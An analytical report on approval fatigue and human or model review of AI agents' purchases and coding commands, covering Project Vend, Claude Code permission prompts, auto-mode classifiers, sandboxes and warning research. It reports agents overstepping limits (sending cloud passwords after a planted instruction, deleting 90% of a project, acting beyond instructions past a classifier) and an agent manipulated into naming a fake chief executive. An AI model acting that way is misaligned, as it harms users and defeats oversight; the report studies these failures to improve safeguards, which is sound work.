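Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock and could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also opened machines in New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on, though the shop still couldn't reliably make a profit even on its most popular items. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them, which made its quotes more realistic, with higher prices and longer waits.

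Claudius never had access to a payment interface, so it had to go to a person before buying anything, which made its approval threshold zero for the whole experiment. It did control prices, discounts, refunds and store credits, and at first Anthropic put almost no limit on how much revenue it could give up through them.

### An AI manager rules on discounts

Anthropic then gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent named Seymour Cash. It set sales targets and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. It also announced that every price had to give a margin of at least 50%. In one message it praised a day's revenue of $408.75 and reported $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000. It gave the remaining amount as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

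After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. The manager refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the requests. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

Refunds usually cost a shop more than discounts. A 20% discount on a $40 item costs $8, while a refund costs the full $40, so one refund can cancel the savings from five refused discounts. Anthropic reported the number of refunds but not their value, so outsiders can't tell whether the manager saved money overall. Anthropic suspected that the shop had started making money in spite of the manager. The fall in discounts may not be the manager's doing, because Anthropic had also improved Claudius's instructions and employees were tiring of asking for deals.

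The manager also failed to catch mistakes that Claudius was about to make. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a fixed price, both agents were ready to agree. The manager called the idea "Brilliant!" and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. It cancelled the plan after a human colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic attributed the manager's weaknesses partly to its running on the same underlying model as Claudius.

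The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer instructions.

An employee also got around the manager during a vote on its name. The employee convinced Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", then suggested "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had become the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in. An approval rule gives little protection if someone can persuade the agent to accept a different approver, which is one reason Link and ChatGPT Wallet ask for a fingerprint or a similar check.

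### Replacing a tired reviewer with a model

Many companies want a model to approve routine actions, to limit approval fatigue. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends running an automated check first and requiring a person's approval only for high-risk or irreversible actions. Makers of coding agents have built similar automated reviewers.

Ramp already sells an agent that reviews company expenses. Its Policy Agent compares each expense with the company's written policy, approves clear cases and sends unclear ones to a person, who can override it. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* lists approving expenses under $1,000 as a common setting. The agent may be on by default for new businesses that keep Ramp's standard approval rules. It does part of the work of managers who review staff expenses, usually after the money is spent.

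When an agent makes a purchase and another agent approves it, the purchase can go through with almost no one looking at it. Ramp's *Identity* gives the example of $486 of software that Claude bought on behalf of an employee named Dana. In a company that lets the Policy Agent approve expenses under $1,000, only Dana would need to see that purchase, and she would see it beforehand only if Claude followed the instruction to ask.

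Ramp claims the Policy Agent is 99% accurate, according to PYMNTS. If 1% of expenses break the policy, a program that approved everything would also be 99% accurate. Ramp's accuracy figure doesn't measure the share of violations the agent catches, which is what matters for a threshold.

Project Vend suggests why a model reviewing an agent's purchases might have a low catch rate. Suppose 5% of an agent's requests are bad and a reviewer with independent judgment catches 70% of them, so 1.5% of requests are bad and get through. Now suppose the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent and shares the misunderstandings behind three quarters of the bad requests. It can catch only 70% of the remaining quarter, so about 4.1% of requests are bad and get through. The second reviewer costs as much to run and lets through almost three times as many bad purchases. A more capable model would make fewer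 mistakes in both roles, but two copies of it would still tend to make the same ones.

A company can reduce this overlap by using a different model as the reviewer, or by giving the reviewer evidence that the buying agent didn't write, such as the shop's record of the cart. The Policy Agent is partly independent in this way, because it checks expenses against receipts and a written policy. Claudius improved most when Anthropic made it follow a procedure, which also suggests that fixed checks help more than a second opinion.

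Project Vend is only one experiment, with models from 2025 and customers who were trying to trick them. The manager decided on discounts and refunds, not purchases, and Anthropic didn't report how many of its decisions were right. Current models make far fewer payment errors on Chen and colleagues' benchmark, so a manager built on one would probably do better.

A company can measure this itself before it hands over approvals. Ramp recommends sending test expenses to human reviewers while the Policy Agent makes its recommendations, then comparing the reviewers' decisions with the agent's recommendations. Because bad expenses are rare in ordinary work, the company would also have to plant some, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for testing people.

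## Permission prompts in coding agents

Stripe, OpenAI and Ramp have not published how often people stop a bad purchase, but Anthropic has published the equivalent figure for its coding agent. Coding agents, such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, write software on the user's computer by editing files and running commands. One wrong command can delete a folder or send a password to a stranger, so most of these agents ask the user first.

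Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by default, Claude Code asked for permission for every file edit and command. This is like approving every purchase, but with far more requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while they work, and reports that asking an agent to reorganise a login system can bring dozens of prompts. Some users face hundreds in a session.

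Commands run by coding agents have no price, so a spending threshold such as $50 can't apply to them. The agents' makers and users can only change which actions need a prompt, and in 2026 they greatly reduced the number that do.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

*How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, May 2026) reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of launch. By August the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), although the two figures may cover different users. The increase could mean that Claude was proposing fewer bad commands or that people had stopped reading the prompts, and the rate alone can't show which.

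Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to show a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't risking their own code, so developers working on real projects may do better. Hasty testers reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain part of the drop if Anthropic didn't randomise the timing. Anthropic also ran the study to support its own replacement for prompts. Even so, the testers missed five in six dangerous commands from the start, while Turan's simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 requests.

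If a review costs $2 and the agent errs 1% of the time, the approval threshold is about $1,200 when reviewers catch 17% of errors and $4,000 when they catch 5%. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught more, but a shopper whose agent rarely errs is more like Anthropic's testers, who saw one bad request in a long run of good ones.

### How users loosen the prompts

People also use full auto-approval more often as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run with it in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports an Anthropic study from February 2026. Among users with 750 or more sessions, the share is above 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the same study, *Measuring agent autonomy*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for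 people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users stop checking each step and instead interrupt when the agent goes off track. The study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes "a steady accumulation of trust" but adds that some users may just be setting the product to suit their preferences. People who last 750 sessions probably also liked working this way from the beginning. Interrupting works for a half-hour coding task but would do little for a purchase, because the payment takes a few seconds.

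Many users loosen the prompts one click at a time. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of the rules were very broad. For example, a developer tired of approving Python test scripts might allow every Python command, including scripts that delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off entirely.

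Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" clicks only widen what an agent may do, and that no product has a principled way to narrow it. Ramp's expiring limit increases are a simple fix that coding agents could copy.

### Habit or earned trust

*Habituation at the Gate* offers a better test of habituation because it follows the same people over time as they review pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before they are added to a project. Reviewing a pull request is slower than answering a permission prompt, and the reviewer sees finished work. The data cover 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub, with 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months of 2025.

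The study splits each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. It starts low because many reviews contain only comments. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The rise in approvals differed by agent.

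| Agent | Reviewers | Approval rate in the earlier half | Change, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's interval excludes zero. Reviewers also wrote less, with comments on specific lines falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review and total words from 18.6 to 13.5. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely changed wrote as much as before.

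Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points, 65% approved more often and 35% less often. Chance accounts for some of the movement in both directions, because the median reviewer did 17 reviews, and with about eight in each half, one different verdict shifts the rate by 12 points.

Rising approval could simply mean that the agents had improved and reviewers had noticed. The study tests this in several ways:

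- **Experience against date.** Better agents should raise approvals for everyone at about the same time. When the study estimated the two effects separately for 343 reviewers, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. But the two increase together for any one person, which makes them hard to separate.
- **Size of the changes.** The median pull request stayed the same size, so reviewers weren't getting easier work by that measure.
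- **Code written by people.** In January, reviewers in the same repositories approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, they approved agents' work about ten points more often than people's.
- **Comments.** The study treats the drop in comments as the best evidence of habit, because a reviewer who had merely come to trust the agents would keep inspecting as carefully.

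The comparison with human code rules out general leniency, but it also counts against tiredness, which should make reviewers more lenient with everyone. It is consistent with growing trust in agents, whether or not they had earned it. The argument from comments is also weak, because people sensibly check a reliable colleague less and good code leaves less to comment on.

By its own account, the study has no measure of code quality, so it can't settle the question. Anthropic's experiment provides stronger evidence because the planted command was certainly bad, yet a smaller share of testers caught it late in a session than earlier. Habit therefore probably explains some of the rise in approvals, but how much is unknown.

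### Incidents, and why people keep approving

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe either demonstrated attacks or flaws that could lead to harm. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them the user had turned on auto-approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. A few involved both.

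The 80 reports involving auto-approval are 28% of the total, and about a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with the prompts off. People who skip prompts may therefore be having accidents at roughly the ordinary rate, so the reports don't prove that auto-approval is dangerous. The comparison is crude, since the reports cover 13 products and the session figure comes from one product a few months later, but it is consistent with prompts preventing very few accidents.

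Some people in the reports also raised a limit for one job and then forgot to lower it. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In the reports where the outcome is known, 40% of the harm was permanent.

Some developers approve permission requests without reading them closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those who answered the permission questions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said there were too many requests to go through and stopped caring because they were so alike. Another clicked through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. A third interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards.

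People also overestimate how carefully they review requests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 13.6% of Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command. About three quarters of respondents said they check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference, because users may only be tired or facing a deadline. The same objection applies to Visa's idea of offering to stop asking after a thousand approvals.

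### Restricting the agent instead of asking

Anthropic's first response to approval fatigue was a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), commands in the sandbox can change files only in the working folder and can reach only approved internet addresses. The same limits apply to any script or program that a command starts. If Claude tries to go outside them, the user gets a permission request. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

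The sandbox is the coding equivalent of a budget with merchant limits. It limits the damage without requiring anyone to judge each step, and it still works when human judgment fails. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud passwords to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. An approval prompt offers little protection when the user has pasted in the instructions. A network limit would have blocked the transfer, just as a merchant limit would block a purchase from a fraudulent shop that had fooled the customer.

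Sandboxes also cause fatigue when they get in the way of ordinary work. Among Zhong and colleagues' reports, 41 involved a sandbox that was too strict for legitimate work or too loose to prevent harm. Many products offer to rerun a blocked command without the sandbox, and users who see this offer repeatedly tend to turn the protection off.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work freely on a copy of the files, then asking the user to accept or discard the changes. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and undid it, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. Reading a password can't be undone, so their system asks before the agent opens sensitive files.

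### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic went further with auto mode, which replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action. It launched as a research preview on March 24, 2026, and became the default on most individual and team plans on August 14. Claude can read files and edit the project's own files without a check, since the user can reverse the edits. The classifier checks everything else and blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user asked for. Claude then looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

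The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands but none of Claude's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that those explanations could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and that including Claude's text made the results worse in tests. Link's customers, by contrast, decide whether to approve a purchase largely from a reason the agent wrote.

In early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up" a pull request has not agreed to overwrite its history, just as a shopper who asks for everything needed for a party has not agreed to a $900 speaker. Anthropic said that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for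 anyone who carefully checked each action.

The August experiment suggests that few people check that carefully. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Adding a human reviewer after the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have required all those prompts.

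Anthropic compared real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Coding agents are the clearest case so far of people requiring fewer approvals as agents improve. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Its reasoning matches the cost comparison for purchases. Failures have become less likely and holding the agent back now means losing more work, though a failure could also do more damage.

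Competition also played a part. OpenAI's Codex has its own automatic reviewer. Anthropic published an outside company's test in which planted instructions succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against one OpenAI model using that reviewer, and in none of 720 attempts against Claude in auto mode. It also advertised that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. But Anthropic measured catch rates before changing the default, which a company racing to loosen its limits would have little reason to do. It still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so a threshold remains, based on possible harm instead of price.

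### Plans, rules and fuller prompts

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. A plan is easier to judge because it describes a whole task in ordinary language, and it arrives while changing course is still easy. Some users reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes. Still, it shows that the same people engage when a request is about something they care about. For a shopping agent, the equivalent is having the user approve a shortlist before the agent fills any carts.

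*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which rules that users wrote in advance did worse than expected. In August 2026, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions were unrequested, including buying $12 of travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. Another saw only the actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested ones. The last group first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money.

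| Result | Approve every action | Model flags actions | Write rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved the insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

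After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions that people stopped was about 20 percentage points lower among those who wrote rules than among those who had to approve every action. The gap with the model-flagging group was about 15 points but wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still required a prompt, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw.

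It isn't clear why they approved so readily. People who had chosen "never" got no prompt, so those who did get one were more willing to approve. This explains little where money is concerned, because 31 of the 35 chose "ask". Even if the other four would all have refused the insurance, 54% would have approved it, compared with 35% of the people who approved every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

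Nothing real was at stake, and some participants joined after Yan had stopped assigning people to groups at random, though the first 94 participants gave similar results. The rules also didn't include dollar amounts. "Ask" amounted to a threshold of zero and "allow" to no limit, and nearly everyone chose "ask" for spending when the only other choices were "allow" and "never". A $50 threshold would have let through both the insurance and the lounge pass without a prompt.

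In the middle group, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people still approved them 46% of the time. A company that uses a model to screen purchases could have the same problem. Auto mode avoids that problem by blocking the action first and leaving Claude to find another way.

Prompts can also tell people more. Hossain and colleagues also tested two versions between their conventional prompt and their fullest one. Across all four, volunteers approved the following shares of forbidden actions:

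- 55.0% with a short description of the action
- 43.3% with the exact details, such as the file and the recipient
- 32.5% with the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps
- 24.2% with the same facts arranged around a statement of the action's combined effect

Most of the improvement came from the extra information. The effect of rearranging it was uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 20 points fewer bad approvals to four points more. The fullest prompts took 33 seconds each, so a developer who saw 100 in a session would spend 55 minutes on them, and would probably soon stop reading them.

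### From commands to purchases

Even with a threshold of zero, the household that makes eight purchases a month could answer a month's prompts in under five minutes. It would take more than six months to reach its fiftieth request, while some developers get that many in a morning. The steep fall in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it is weak evidence about someone who gets two requests a week. That person can also judge a request more easily than a developer facing a cryptic command, because they know whether they wanted the item.

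An approval threshold works for purchases because they have prices. Software can easily check whether an $80 purchase exceeds a $50 limit, but a harmless-looking command can run a script that does almost anything. A wallet can therefore ask for approval only on the purchases where a mistake would cost most. Makers of coding agents had to build a classifier to pick out risky commands, and it still makes mistakes.

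Mistaken purchases can be harder to undo than mistaken file edits. A developer can often restore a file easily, which is why auto mode lets Claude edit a project's files freely. A refund may cover only part of the price, and buying a nonrefundable ticket, like leaking a password, is hard to reverse. A wallet should therefore have a higher approval threshold for a shop with free returns than for an airline.

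The coding evidence applies most directly to company agents that buy all day and to programs that pay each other fractions of a cent. An employee who approves 200 purchases a day is in the same position as the testers who had already answered 50 prompts. A budget, a list of permitted sellers and a separate program that declines suspicious payments would probably protect the company better than that employee would.

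A single task can already involve both kinds of approval. Stripe offers a command-line tool that coding agents can use to pay through Link. Even if auto mode lets the agent run the command without a prompt, Link still requires the customer to approve the payment with a fingerprint.

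## Browser warnings, login prompts and security alerts

Coding agents have been asking for permission for only a few years. Web browsers have shown security warnings for much longer, and their makers have measured how millions of people respond. Psychologists have also studied airport baggage screeners and radiologists, who, like someone approving an agent's purchases, look through a long run of harmless cases for a few bad ones. Researchers in these older fields distinguish two causes of a low catch rate. People become habituated, and they miss a larger share of bad cases when bad cases are rare.

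### How attention fades over days and weeks

Attention to a security warning drops after the first viewing. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at warnings. Activity in the visual areas fell sharply the second time a warning appeared, then kept falling.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested whether attention to warnings recovers overnight. They scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered from one day to the next, but the brain scans showed no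 significant recovery by the last day.

Half the warnings looked the same every time, while the rest changed, with a new symbol, a red background, or an animation that made the box jiggle or grow. People still got used to the changing warnings, but more slowly.

People who look less at a familiar warning may still respond correctly, so the same researchers ran a second experiment that recorded responses. They built an app store and had 102 students download and rank three apps from it each weekday for three weeks, on their own phones. Before each download, the store listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they should always refuse, one of which was "Charge purchases to your credit card". They saw about five lists a day, and 37% of the lists contained a forbidden permission.

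At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who saw the same warning design every time refused 55%, and those who saw a changing design refused 76%. The odds of a refusal fell by about 2.7% with each further warning in the first group and by about 1.2% in the second. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of a refusal, although that estimate is imprecise.

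No app did any harm, so the students may have sensibly concluded that the warnings could safely be ignored. That could explain some of the decline in both groups, but not the gap between them, because the apps were just as harmless for the students with changing warnings. Refusing an app also meant finding another one, which may have become tiresome by the third week.

The experiment is closer to everyday shopping than the coding studies are, because the prompts came a few at a time, with a night's rest between batches. Each student saw about 71 warnings. The household that makes eight purchases a month would need almost nine months to see as many, and it would have longer breaks. But its approval requests would arrive among many other phone notifications, about 26 a day for the average Android user according to a count cited by Vance and colleagues, and people seem to carry habits over from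 one kind of message to another. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) describes an earlier phishing study in which one participant ignored a warning because it "looked like warnings I see at work which I know to ignore".

### Why Chrome users ignored a warning that Firefox users obeyed

Repetition doesn't fully explain how people respond to warnings, because their responses also vary widely between different warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million real warnings in May and June 2013. The warnings covered sites that spread malicious software, phishing sites that imitate real ones to steal passwords, and sites whose identity the browser couldn't verify. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the site.

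| Warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Site's identity not verified | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Almost every malware and phishing warning was correct, so people stopped between 77% and 93% of these real dangers, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The browsers showed these warnings only when they had evidence of danger, whereas a coding agent asks the same question about safe and dangerous commands. A spending threshold is closer to the coding agent's prompt. With a $50 threshold, a request to approve an $80 grinder shows that the price is over the limit, but gives no hint that anything is wrong with the grinder.

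Browser warnings about a site's identity are mostly false alarms, often because the site's owner let a certificate expire or set it up badly. Chrome users dismissed these warnings more than twice as often as Firefox users did. The Firefox figure comes from people testing an early version, but that can't explain much of such a large gap.

Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues then showed a copy of Firefox's warning to a random sample of Chrome users, and the click-through rate fell from 67.9% to 56.1% (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome’s SSL Warning*, 2014). The copy left out Firefox's final pop-up window, at which 15% of people turned back. Allowing for the pop-up, the researchers estimated that design explained 12 to 20 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

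Much of the remaining gap probably came from how long each browser stored a user's decision. By default, Firefox never repeated the warning for a site that the user had chosen to visit, while Chrome kept showing it. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one suspect site and visits a second one nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and dismisses one, a click-through rate of 50%. For the same visits in Chrome, she sees ten and dismisses nine, a rate of 90%.

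Approval rates are hard to compare between products. A wallet that remembers approved shops will show a lower approval rate than one that asks every time, even if its customers are no more careful.

Akhawe and Felt also saw signs of fatigue within Chrome. The most common identity error made up 56% of these warnings, and users dismissed it 82% of the time. Expired certificates made up 18%, and users dismissed those warnings only 57% of the time. The median time to dismiss a warning was about 1.7 seconds for the most common error and 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings.

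### Why people miss what they rarely see

A reviewer who has seen very few messages can still miss a bad one if bad ones are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it by having volunteers look for weapons or tools in simulated X-ray images of bags. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that volunteers missed rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across many such tasks, miss rates rise from about 10% to between 30% and 40% when targets are rare.

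People who miss rare targets can usually still tell a target from a harmless object, but they want more evidence before they object and they stop looking sooner. They also raise fewer false alarms. A person who has approved 300 good purchases in a row would behave the same way, giving each new one a shorter look and assuming that anything odd has an innocent explanation.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of these cancers in ordinary work than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence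 visual search performance* reports miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners.

Checking a purchase request differs from searching an X-ray because the shopper already knows what she asked for. If she asked for a grinder, she will immediately notice a request to buy a suitcase. The two tasks are more alike when the error is a detail in an otherwise correct order, such as the wrong voltage, a nonrefundable fare or a second booking for the same hotel room.

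Feedback makes the effect worse, which is a concern for purchases. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets if they learned after each trial whether they had been right, because they were repeatedly told that no target had been there. Without feedback the effect was weaker, and in a few tasks it disappeared. Shoppers get this kind of feedback constantly, since they learn that approving was right each time an approved purchase arrives in good order.

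### A thousand purchase requests

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 purchase requests and 5 of them are bad. That is a little higher than the rate in breast screening, where doctors find three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The table compares three reviewers. The first catches 90% of bad requests, as people do in the laboratory when targets are common. The second catches 60%, as they do when targets are rare. The third matches Anthropic's testers. Each review takes 14 cents' worth of the reviewer's time.

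| Catch rate | Bad purchases stopped, on average | Chance that at least one gets through | Price above which a review pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | 41% | $31 |
| 60% | 3 | 92% | $47 |
| 13.6% | 0.7 | Almost 100% | $206 |

Even the careful reviewer lets at least one bad purchase through two times in five. The last column applies the cost comparison from earlier.

The reviewer will also refuse some good purchases. If the 8% rate of wrong refusals that Hossain and colleagues measured held here, the reviewer would refuse about 80 of the 995 good requests, and around 95% of all refusals would be mistakes. A reviewer who keeps hearing from colleagues that their refusals were wrong will learn to approve.

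The prevalence effect also raises thresholds as agents improve, because reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. If an agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 60% as a result, the formula's threshold rises to 7.5 times its original level, compared with five times if the catch rate had stayed at 90%.

### False alarms in security teams

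Large organisations employ analysts who watch for attacks on their computer systems, often in a dedicated security operations centre. Software scans events such as logins and file transfers and alerts the analysts to any that look suspicious. Analysts suffer from approval fatigue, which their profession calls alert fatigue.

Suppose a million events include 100 attacks, and security software flags 99% of the attacks and 1% of everything else. It produces 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about one alert in a hundred is real. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take one analyst 42 weeks of full-time work. An analyst with that queue will start closing familiar alerts in bulk, reading only those marked severe, or writing a rule that hides a whole type of alert. Many of the false alerts correctly identify unusual activity that turns out to be harmless. For example, when an administrator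 logs in from abroad at 3 a.m., the analyst has to find out that she is on holiday and fixing a server.

The team can instead make the software less sensitive. Suppose it flags 80% of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless events. The queue shrinks to about 1,080 alerts, of which 80 are real. If the analysts caught 60% of the attacks in the long queue and catch 90% in the short one, they now stop 72 attacks, up from 59. The figures are invented, but they show how asking people less often can make an organisation safer. However, 20 attacks now raise no alert, so the analysts can't catch them however careful they are.

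This works because the software hides mostly harmless events, so an alert in the short queue is about seven times as likely to be real. A price threshold sorts purchases by how much a mistake would cost, not by how likely one is. Unless the agent makes more errors on expensive purchases, bad ones will be just as rare above $50 as below it. Raising the threshold can reduce habituation, since the reviewer sees fewer messages, but it doesn't reduce the prevalence effect.

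### Login requests that the user did not make

Many services protect accounts by sending an approval request to the user's phone whenever someone enters the password. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger these requests repeatedly, perhaps late at night, until the user approves the login by mistake or to make the requests stop.

Services responded with number matching, in which the login screen shows a short number that the user has to type into their phone to approve the login. A user who didn't start the login can't see the number, so an absent-minded tap no longer lets an attacker in. An attacker can still phone the victim, pretend to be from the IT department and read out the number, but that takes more work for each victim.

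Number matching holds up better than most remedies because it doesn't depend on the user staying alert. Even a bored or sleepy user who approves logins out of habit can't type a number they can't see. Services also send fewer requests by remembering a user's own devices, so the remaining requests are more likely to deserve attention.

Purchases by agents need a different check, because the customer usually did ask for something and the doubt is about whether the agent chose well. The fingerprint that Link and ChatGPT Wallet require proves that the customer is there, but the customer can give it without reading the screen. A wallet could have the customer type the total or pick the right product from three pictures. Either would stop a reflexive approval and catch some gross errors, but not an agent's mistaking a blade grinder for a burr grinder.

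### What restores attention, and for how long

Changing a warning's appearance is the remedy with the best evidence, though that evidence covers only three weeks. Over that period, the rate at which students heeded warnings fell 11 points when the warnings' appearance changed and 32 points, to 55%, when it didn't. At the same pace of decline, the students with changing warnings would also have reached 55% after about nine weeks, so variation seems to delay the decline rather than prevent it. It also takes more design work, since Vance and colleagues used 16 designs and rotated them every four days.

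The effect of a better message may last longer. The copied Firefox warning's advantage showed no sign of fading during the experiment, though the experiment lasted only ten days. Weinberger and Felt report that a later overhaul of the warning's text and layout increased the share of people who heeded it by 25 percentage points. Adding drawings of a policeman or a criminal staring at the user made almost no difference.

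Extra clicks barely help, since 98% of the Chrome users who clicked the first button on the copied warning also clicked the second. Most people appear to decide once, when they see the warning, and then click through the remaining steps. Firefox's pop-up, which stopped 15%, showed technical details about the problem, so a step that gives people something new to consider may work better than one that only slows them down.

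Remedies for the prevalence effect have a worse record. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more rare targets. In that one, the researchers inserted short bursts of trials in which targets were common and told people whether they were right, then returned to rare targets without feedback. The bursts made people more willing to report a target, even after targets became rare again, but also led to more false alarms.

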